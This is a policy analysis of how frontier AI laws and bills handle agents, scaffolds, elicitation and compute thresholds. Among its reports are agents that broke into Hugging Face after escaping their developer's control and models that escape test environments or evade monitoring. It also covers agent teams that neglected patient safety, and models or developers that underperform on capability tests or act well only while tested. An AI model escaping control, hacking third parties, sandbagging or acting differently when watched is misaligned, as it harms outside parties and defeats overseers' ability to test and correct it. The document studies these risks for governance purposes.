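The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". These companies may have done more than they published, and the Code requires signatories to describe their elicitation to the AI Office, not to the public. But xAI had signed the chapter that contains Appendix 3.2, and outsiders could not tell whether the company met the standard.

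The entries for the other three companies show that they used a method, but not how well they used it. "Scaffolds", for example, could mean a week's work or a year's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. None gave a good, detailed list of the conditions under which the company elicited the model's abilities.

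*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique posted online, argues that poor elicitation often leads companies to underestimate their models. It adds that Google DeepMind concluded its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities without giving the threshold it had used. Without the threshold, readers can't tell whether any margin was left, even if the test was good.

A company's promises about future tests matter more for later scaffolds. California requires large frontier developers to keep the promises they make in their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether the company describes how post-training enhancements affect its assessments. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on that criterion, with 50% each, and seven of the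 twelve scored 10% or less.

Microsoft earned its 50% by promising to re-evaluate its models at least every six months to follow progress in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic earned its score by taking widely available enhancements into account when judging a model's abilities. Scores for testing frequency were just as uneven. Anthropic got 100% for setting both a time interval and an amount of additional computing that would trigger a new test. The South Korean company Naver got 90% for promising tests every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance. Seven companies again scored 10% or less.

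Companies did better on explaining their elicitation methods, where OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, although five companies scored zero. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company could score well without running the tests it promised, or badly despite testing constantly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since updated their frameworks. It credits Anthropic with "strong elicitation" in its tests of autonomous research and of scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of its own aims. For risk assessment as a whole, of which elicitation is one of six parts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Mistral, which has signed the EU Code, failed, as did Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The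 gap between the three leading companies and the rest therefore remained, though a panel's letter grades measure it only roughly.

The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff begin using a model widely. A test done before public release can still be too late if hundreds of agents are already running on the company's own computers.

### A team can behave differently from its members

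Elicitation and margins mostly address agents' ability. The way people arrange agents can also change what the agents choose to do, and adding a few points to an ability score won't account for that.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents (a project manager and eight programmers) that all ran on the same model. One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

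No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and a program had to treat at least 27 of those 28. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Even a program that treated only 27 patients and discharged the other 73 would average (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100, or $1,445 per patient, which was too high to meet the cost goal. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to give up.

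A second job, a news recommender, set a limit on misinformation against a target for views. The table gives the difference in average safety score between the team and the single agent:

| Model | Sepsis, change in share of cases caught | News, change in share of articles that were not misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
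| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −12 to −17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. A developer who had tested the model only by itself could not have predicted either result, and one who had tested teams only on the news job would have been badly wrong about the result on the sepsis job.

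In the sepsis experiment, the gap arose mainly because agents in a team left the overall result to somebody else. They were less likely to run the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours, 84% of the gap disappeared. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. Another Claude model had identified the behaviours from the transcripts. It had to support its judgements with quotations, but it had access to each run's outcome, so some judgements may have been biased.

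Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and able to change any file. This brought the teams back to about the single agent's level in most cases, though Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the news job.

All five models were Anthropic's, and the jobs forced a choice between safety and business goals that many real tasks don't. The experiment also didn't involve weapons or cyberattacks. It is still good evidence that a safe result for one agent doesn't automatically apply to a team of agents. The remedy depends on whoever designs the team, often a downstream builder with no duties under the state laws.

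### Retesting, better scaffolds and monitoring

A developer that can test again doesn't have to foresee everything. At the illustrative rate of a threefold improvement per year, a margin must be a factor of about 1.7 to last six months and 27 to last three years. Regular tests replace a long forecast with a series of short ones, which is the best argument for promises like Microsoft's. But the tests are useful only if the company can act on a bad result. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards, restrict tools or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights can't do any of this to the copies already in circulation.

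Testing with the best public scaffolds takes little effort and closes the avoidable part of the gap. For software work it may be nearly enough, since METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds. It seems less adequate in specialised fields. On the biological data tasks in *SpatialBench*, a harness built for that work beat Claude Code by almost 14 points with the same model, a gain that testing with only the best-known public agent would have missed. People who build scaffolds for attacks also have little reason to publish them. Testers can partly make up for this by building specialised scaffolds themselves, provided they keep some tasks unseen until the final test. Choosing the best of ten scaffolds on the final test itself would inflate the score by chance, just as choosing the best of 40 prompts would.

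Monitoring after release can catch arrangements that no tester thought of, such as a badly organised team of agents, but only once somebody is using them. That delay may be acceptable for a faulty refund agent, but it is much less acceptable for a cyberattack. The EU Code tries to get ahead of attackers by having signatories give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators can try each new scaffold as it appears.

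These methods together make a modest margin defensible for a hosted model. A developer that publishes its weights can still retest the model and learn what others have built, but it needs a margin that covers the whole time people will use the model, and nobody has a reliable forecast for that long.

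## What wording have other bills and laws tried?

Lawmakers had wording that covered tools and scaffolds before any of the three state laws existed. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, expressly included copies of a model that someone had given tools or combined with other software. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and SB 53, so the narrower wording of SB 53 was probably deliberate. Later bills in Illinois and Congress define their scope differently, though most still start from training compute.

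### SB 1047 and its "derivatives"

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), set out the bill's definitions with the committee's proposed amendments. A "covered model" was one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. Because a model had to meet both conditions, models just above 10^26 could fall outside the definition as computing became cheaper.

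The bill defined a "post-training modification" as changing a covered model's capabilities "by any means". Its examples were fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. Building an agent usually involves at least two of these.

A copy of a covered model changed in these ways was a "covered model derivative", and so was an unmodified copy. The exception was heavy fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations or more had created a new covered model and became its developer. For a model that originally took 2 × 10^26 operations and enough money to qualify, the results would have been:

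| What a builder adds | Status of the result | Who is the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, browser and memory | Derivative | Original trainer |
| The same, plus 10^24 operations of fine-tuning | Derivative | Original trainer |
| 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning | New covered model | Builder |

The wording in the middle row makes clear, as SB 53 does not, that a company in Airbnb's position, which lightly fine-tunes someone else's very large model, would not have been a developer. A company that only wrote a scaffold would not have been one either. SB 1047 dealt with agents by adding to the duties of the model's original trainer, and it gave agent builders no duties.

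It also did not cover agents built on smaller models, because a derivative had to be a copy of a covered model. The bill would not have applied to the open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, however good its scaffold was.

### What the clause asked of developers

Before using or releasing a covered model, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to adopt reasonable safeguards to stop the model *or its derivatives* from causing such harm, and could not release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that either could cause it.

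Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a covered model that is harmless as a chatbot but could attack a water system if given a command line and a suitable scaffold. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which may or may not examine the model in that setup. SB 1047 would have required the company to consider whether agents that other people built with the model posed an unreasonable risk, and to keep the weights private if they did.

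The shutdown duty was narrower. The developer had to be able to shut down the derivatives it controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. The committee stressed this to reassure open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

The bill passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, but trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. In reply to common complaints, the committee argued that the requirements weren't onerous, that they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do, and that the bill created no licensing system. But the fine for a first violation could reach 10% of what the company had spent developing the model, excluding labour. For a model with more than $100 million of computing, the maximum fine would be at least $10 million, compared with $1 million under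 SB 53.

The derivative clause made the other duties harder to meet, because a developer can test its own product but not every program that someone might later attach to a published model. The word "reasonable" would have spared a careful developer from having to foresee everything, but a court would have decided afterwards how much care was enough. A good argument for the clause is that nobody can recall published weights, so the developer is the last party able to prevent the harm.

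The clause remained in the bill after June. A digest of a later version on the legislation site LegiPlex still refers to the risk that a "covered model or covered model derivative" will cause or materially enable a critical harm. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes three frontier AI bills from the year after the veto, one of them Wiener's, as focusing on transparency, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. All three dropped some of SB 1047's most disputed provisions, such as liability for developers.

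That probably explains why the derivative clause was dropped too. A duty to prevent harm has to specify which models' harms count, and the list of modifications did that. A law that mostly requires companies to publish their own plans needs such a list less. The list would still have helped determine when a changed model needs a new transparency report, a decision SB 53 largely leaves to the company.

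SB 1047 also weakens the argument that SB 53 treats a whole agent as a "model". The 2024 bill had already defined *artificial intelligence* as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy", and SB 53 uses almost the same words to define an *artificial intelligence model*. SB 53's drafters may have reused a standard definition without meaning to include the scaffold.

### A model as part of a system

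Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), took the opposite approach and explicitly separated models from systems, defining a model as an "engineered or machine-based component of a system". Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026, and it did not become law. Illinois did enact a different bill with a very similar name, SB 315.

If a model is a component, an agent is the system that contains it, and the scaffold is another component. This wording would have ended most of the argument about whether an agent is a "model" in California. Apart from three words, the definition is almost identical to California's.

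The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations or one with "a compute cost that exceeds $100,000,000", but it doesn't specify that the cost must be for training. A developer might spend $30 million on computing to train a model and another $80 million to run it for customers. If inference counts, the total is $110 million and the model is covered. The drafters probably meant training costs, as SB 1047 did, but on a literal reading a model could become a frontier model through heavy use.

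Developers would have had reason to want this coverage because SB 3444 limited their liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol, would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Those harms included autonomous conduct that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. If a customer's agent did that, the bill could protect the company that trained the model, but not a customer that built the agent without training a model.

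Two clauses suit agents better than California's wording does. A developer could skip a new protocol and report for a model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated. The developer also had to explain in its protocol how it decides that a model "presents material new risks". Both tests depend on what the model can do or cause, so they could apply to a new scaffold on unchanged weights.

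A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The developer would then have to follow the EU Code's rule on updating a report when a model gets new tools. It could avoid that rule by qualifying through an agreement with a federal agency or by meeting the bill's own terms.

Using the word "system" in a law doesn't by itself make scaffolding count toward whether the law applies. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require government testing of "advanced artificial intelligence systems". The bill defines those systems by training compute, so it wouldn't cover an agent built on a smaller model. It considers autonomy only once a system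 is covered. According to the text on Congress.wiki, a plan for permanent oversight would draw on test results about autonomous decision-making, self-replication and scheming, among other things.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The first of the year's main federal proposals, the frontier bill H.R. 9925, began as part of a much larger draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925 separately on 23 July and that the House referred it to two committees.

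The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the usual threshold of 10^26 operations and includes any "other substantial modification" by the developer in the total. California's wording is "other material modifications", which it doesn't define.

H.R. 9925 defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model, and "adding a new feature", none of which requires the developer to change the model's weights.

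The hypothetical company that put its January model in a June product with a browser and longer unattended runs probably owes no new transparency report in California, but it probably would under H.R. 9925. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says that every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A browser is a new feature, and longer unattended runs look like a significant change in deployment. The company could still argue that the change didn't call for a new risk assessment, but it couldn't decide for itself that only further training counts as a substantial modification. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set the criteria by regulation within 180 days of enactment.

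The definition has less effect in two other situations. A new harness for the company's own staff would not be a change in deployment, because the bill uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to third parties. If a customer adds the browser, nobody would owe a report, as in California.

For the trigger, the definition changes almost nothing, because a new feature takes so little computing to build and test.

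The Under Secretary could change the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but only upwards. This fits badly with the bill's instruction to choose the level that best captures models presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded that a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations was dangerous, they could not lower the threshold to cover it. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute thresholds in either direction from 2027, although the $100 million condition would have remained.

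H.R. 9925 also has different size tests from the state laws. To count as large, a frontier developer needs over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would count as large under the bill but not under the state laws' revenue test. Spending on "modification" and "evaluation" counts, so the cost of building scaffolds might help make a frontier developer "large", though it couldn't make a company a frontier developer.

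The federal bill requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. California's requirement covers only models that the developer will use "extensively" in this way. The federal bill also adds help with a "cyber weapon", which it doesn't define, to the list of catastrophic risks, without requiring that the model act unsupervised. An agent's help to a criminal might therefore count even if the criminal approves every command the agent proposes, as long as that help isn't publicly available.

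### Incidents without injuries

H.R. 9925 differs most from the state laws in incident reporting. It lists the same four kinds of incident as California but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control. The deception category never had that requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds therefore require no harm, and gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

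The Hugging Face break-in would have been much easier to classify under this wording. OpenAI lost control of its agents, which is enough if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train. Nobody would have had to work out whether the agents deceived their developer or whether the test was designed to make them do so.

Sponsors didn't add this in response to the break-in. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the June draft with the state laws, finds that the draft had already dropped the requirement of actual harm. The draft had no deception category, which the July bill restored. It also allowed deaths and damage to be added up across several incidents, whereas H.R. 9925 went back to a "single incident". The June wording would have been clearer for a case in which thousands of copies of one agent each steal a modest sum.

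H.R. 9925 relies on private verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess the largest developers. Applicants must explain how their tests will keep up with technical changes, and a verifier loses its licence if its methods become obsolete. A verifier that kept testing models with last year's harness would risk losing its licence, at least where a better harness would change the result.

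### Approval without a fixed threshold

A few days before the June draft, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new models, Roll Call reports. GPT-5.6 is an example of how such a review could work. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it then released the models only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

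An official who judges a model by its capabilities can ask to see it with its tools connected, and can consider a weak model in a strong scaffold if the combination looks dangerous. No statute has to define a "material modification" first. But companies can't tell in advance what will lead to a request, and outsiders can't easily check whether officials treated two companies alike. A voluntary process also depends on the company showing officials the product it plans to sell.

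### The three bills of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three main proposals before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison is about the bills' powers, not the definitions that determine which models they cover.

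Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of this version.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues regard as writing the administration's existing practice into law. Independent verification organisations would evaluate the models. Tying the licence to release raises the January and June problem again, because a company could get a cautious assistant approved and later turn it into a much more independent agent, unless approval also covers changes in tools and autonomy.

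The SAFE AI Act would control agents most directly. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Jacobs refers to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican.

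Hashim and colleagues describe three provisions that bear on agents:

- Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment. That could catch a dangerous agent while only the company's staff were using it.
- Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would have been such a third party in July.
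- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

The last provision would let a regulator directly set a minimum level of supervision. None of the state laws specifies how much autonomy an agent may have.

The same body could also limit the growth of a model's capabilities, or of the inputs to its development. Building a better scaffold takes very few inputs, so a limit on training compute would hardly restrict it. A limit on capabilities might restrict it, depending on how the regulator ran its tests. On a test like ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness could determine whether a company had exceeded its limit.

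The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders to halt a model available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Scaffolds and models would have changed considerably by then.

### The texts compared

SB 53 is included as the enacted baseline. Dashes mark points on which the published comparisons and summaries discussed above give no detail.

| Text | Status | Trigger | Tools, autonomy or internal use | Who may change the threshold | Must a reportable incident cause harm? |
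|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Over 10^26 operations | Autonomy in the definition of catastrophic risk; extensive internal use in the framework | Legislature | Yes, except for deception |
| California SB 1047, June 2024 version | Vetoed | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, or heavy fine-tuning of a covered model | Adding tools or software creates a derivative | State agency from 2027, but not the $100 million | No, but it must increase the risk of critical harm |
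| Illinois SB 3444 | Not enacted | Over 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute | Model is a "component of a system" | Legislature | No incident reporting |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced | Training compute | Autonomous decision-making among the test results | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Introduced | Over 10^26 operations | New features can require a new report; framework covers internal use | Commerce official, upwards only | Only one kind of four |
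| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not law | — | — | — | — |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | — | Approval before release | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | — | Tests before internal use; minimum human oversight | — | — |

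## Should something other than training compute trigger these laws?

Training compute should probably remain the first test of whether a law applies, because a company can calculate it in advance and a regulator has some chance of checking it. But the American threshold is now too high to work alone, since according to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are below it. A second test based on the company's size and spending looks like the most practical addition. Triggers based on what an agent can do, or how long it acts alone, are more closely tied to the danger but much harder to define and check.

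### The case for training compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that a compute threshold should be a first filter, which picks out a few models for closer examination and leaves the rest alone. Defenders of such thresholds mostly don't claim that the number of training operations measures danger. The $250 billion threshold in American banking law similarly selects banks for closer supervision without measuring how likely each one is to fail.

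Training compute thresholds covered very few models at first. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024, no known model had passed 10^26 operations and about 20 had passed 10^25.

A filter for models also catches many of the most capable agents, because people usually build those agents on one of the most capable models. Liu and Han ran strong and weak models in the same minimal harness and found that a scaffold does little without a strong model.

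The company that trained the model is also much easier to find than the companies that build on it. Anyone with a laptop and an account can write a scaffold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which regulators can track. President Biden's executive order also set a threshold for data centres of 10^20 operations per second. A data centre with that capacity, which few companies have, would take about 12 days at full capacity to reach 10^26 operations.

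These are good reasons to count training operations, but not to keep the threshold at 10^26. The threshold is useful only if it covers the models most worth examining, and a company can now train a frontier model with fewer operations.

### California's criteria

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year. Under section 22757.14, in AGORA's copy of the Act, the department must consider three practical questions about any definition:

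- Can a company tell whether it is covered before it trains or deploys a model?
- Is the test simple?
- Can anyone other than the developer verify the result?

The department must also consider the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and follow any federal definition that fits the Act's purposes.

The three questions favour training compute, but none of them is about danger, so a trigger as irrelevant as the length of a company's name would also do well on them. The link to danger comes from a separate instruction that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development. A training compute trigger can do well on all three questions and still fail that instruction if the threshold is too high.

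### Correcting the count

Pistillo and Villalobos would keep compute thresholds but adjust the count for four techniques that let a developer get more ability from less training. They were writing about the EU's Act and Biden's order, before SB 53 existed. Applied to the open-weight model in the worked example, which took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, their corrections would give these results:

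| Technique | Correction | Result for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute | The builder's 10^24 is 2.5%, so it doesn't count |
| Reusing another model, for instance by distillation | Allow for a saving of up to about 10 times | Up to 4 × 10^26 |
| Expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one | Allow for a saving of 20% to 76% | 5 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 |
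| Using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute | Allow for a saving of about 100 times | About 4 × 10^27 |

The second and third corrections would apply only if the original developer had used those techniques, which the builder may have no way to find out. The total stays at 4 × 10^25 if the developer trained the model from scratch, but it could be ten times that, well above the American threshold, if the developer distilled the model from a larger one. The builder would then struggle to tell in advance whether it was working with a frontier model, and an outsider would struggle even more.

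The correction factors are also rough. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the factors come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. The 15% rule is based on the finding that fine-tuning at about that level improves performance by roughly 2%, a small effect on which to base a legal duty. California avoids the issue by counting all of a developer's fine-tuning.

None of the four corrections covers scaffolds, which Pistillo and Villalobos leave to later research. A correction for scaffolds would need a compute-equivalent gain for each scaffold and task, and most of those figures don't exist.

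### Counting computation during use

Inference compute can partly replace training compute, so a law could count both. The builder's fine-tuned model was trained with 4.1 × 10^25 operations and would need about 2.4 times as many to reach the threshold. Under Ord's rule of thumb, running it with 3.6 times the usual inference compute would have the same effect as that extra training.

But agents often use far more inference than that. At 100 times the usual amount, the same rule would put every model trained with more than about 4 × 10^24 operations over the American threshold. The trigger would then cover many ordinary agents, and somebody would first have to define the "usual" amount.

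If the threshold included inference, the builder also couldn't know in advance whether it was covered. One customer might use its agent for three minutes and another for three days, so the same product could be above the threshold for one and below it for the other. Ord raises a similar objection, arguing that the existing laws regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and that a threshold including inference would be a different and harder kind of rule.

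Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, gives four more reasons against counting inference. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that:

- researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference than with training;
- several people can run copies of the same agent on one task without knowing about each other;
- an agent can save its results and use them later, so it isn't clear where one run ends and the next begins;
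- an agent that keeps learning while it works blurs the line between inference and training.

Verification would also be hard. A large training run usually happens in one place, but Ord notes that a company can easily spread inference across many data centres, which makes it harder for governments to track.

As a simpler alternative, Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. A developer would know before training whether it planned such post-training, and customers can usually see whether a product has settings for longer reasoning.

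If the developer of the open-weight model in the example had trained it to reason at length, the model would be covered and the developer would have duties. Whether the builder had duties would still depend on whose computing counts, which SB 53 leaves unclear.

Ord worries that two thresholds would make the law more complicated and less clear-cut. The bigger problem is that by 2026 leading developers routinely train their models to reason, so the lower threshold would apply to almost every model that matters. In practice the proposal would cut the threshold to a hundredth of its present level, which a legislature could do more simply by changing the number.

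### Measured capability

Governor Newsom asked in his SB 1047 veto message whether "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", meaning the cost and number of computations. Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to evaluate those risks.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 came close to this. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the version of 16 May 2024, which covered a model trained with enough computing that it could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". As algorithms improved, the clause would have covered models trained with fewer and fewer operations. The open-weight model in the example might well have qualified if its developer had used 2026 methods.

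No known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so nobody could have said what score a model had to match. The final bill dropped the clause.

Scaffolds cause a further problem, because a model's benchmark score depends on the harness used to test it. GPT-6 Astra would fall below an 80% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness but exceed it in the adapted one, so a law with that threshold would have to specify a harness. If it required the best one available, a developer could suddenly become covered because someone else had published a better harness. Requiring a standard harness would avoid this, but the law would then miss much of the capability that scaffolds add.

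Developers would also have a reason to score badly. A company that wanted to avoid the law could do less elicitation, or train the model on material less relevant to the test. A government testing body could do its own elicitation, but it would first have to decide which models to test.

Caputo raises that issue about the EU, where the law already allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities. The AI Office can't examine every model, so Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. Regulators seem to need a quicker way to choose which models to examine, and training compute is the obvious candidate. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is useful as an exception to the threshold but would be hard to use in its place.

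### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about perplexity, a measure that falls somewhere between compute and capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. His essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), also made OpenAI's own measurements public.

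Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A tester takes text the model has not seen and records the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. The calculation is:

loss = − average of log(probability given to the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and before reinforcement learning.

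On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would need safeguards before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The suggested measure was perplexity. The limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measure as a legal trigger.

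Perplexity would have one clear advantage over compute as a trigger. If a developer finds an algorithm that produces the same pretrained model with a third of the operations, the model's compute total falls but its perplexity doesn't change. A perplexity threshold would therefore still catch efficient models like the ones Anthropic trained in 2026. Developers can also forecast perplexity fairly well from the compute and data they plan to use.

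Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the data and called loss "an excellent research tool", but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most important problem with using loss as the measure is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's overall score for each model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

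Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade the limit by changing how they train, so that the loss looks worse but the finished model is just as good. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

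Kaplan works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and would have its own reasons to prefer one measure over another. But the comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5 is still a strong argument, because both are OpenAI models. The argument is even stronger for agents. The state laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning, while perplexity ignores that stage as well as the scaffold, tools and memory. The builder in the example could turn its downloaded model into a powerful agent without changing the perplexity score.

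Verification depends on who holds the test text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 models on text from its own codebase. Outsiders don't have that text, so they can't repeat the measurement. If OpenAI published it, other developers would probably soon train their models on it. An independent body could keep a secret text and run the test itself, which would be easy for open-weight models but would need the company's cooperation for the rest.

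Cotra and colleagues also report that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If lawmakers had set a limit in 2025 by extending the old trend, models would have reached it far sooner than expected.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant of the three to agents, but also the hardest to express as a number in a statute.

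### How long an agent acts alone

Osogami would regulate an agent by how autonomously it operates, regardless of how developers made it. Osogami treats single actions as harmless because developers can identify and exclude the harmful ones. A few actions together are probably safe too, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions chosen to achieve a goal is safe.

In its simplest form, the rule raises the number of actions an agent may take in a row by one at a time. If sequences of up to 99 actions have proved to be very low risk, the agent may take 100. Once people have enough experience with 100, they can allow 101. Osogami would prohibit sequences that are too long or too different from those already known to be safe.

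A trigger based on the limit on an agent's unattended steps would cover the builder in the example, whatever the size of the model. The builder could also know in advance whether it was covered, because it sets that limit. A regulator could use the agent's log of its actions to see whether the agent was safe, without having to judge the state of the whole world.

The weak point is the count of actions. One command can start a program that performs a million operations, so a log might show one action or a million. Osogami's own objection to counting inference also applies, because an agent could stop after 100 actions, save its notes, and let a new session continue. A developer could also give 100 actions each to 700 agents, roughly the number involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and a limit on each agent would be a poor measure of what they could do together.

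Showing that a given length is safe would also take a huge number of runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in disaster, testers would need about 30,000 runs without one. They would have to start again for each new length, and for the worst disasters even one failure would be unacceptable. Osogami acknowledges that testing for such risks in the real world could cause irreversible harm, and that agents may behave well only during tests.

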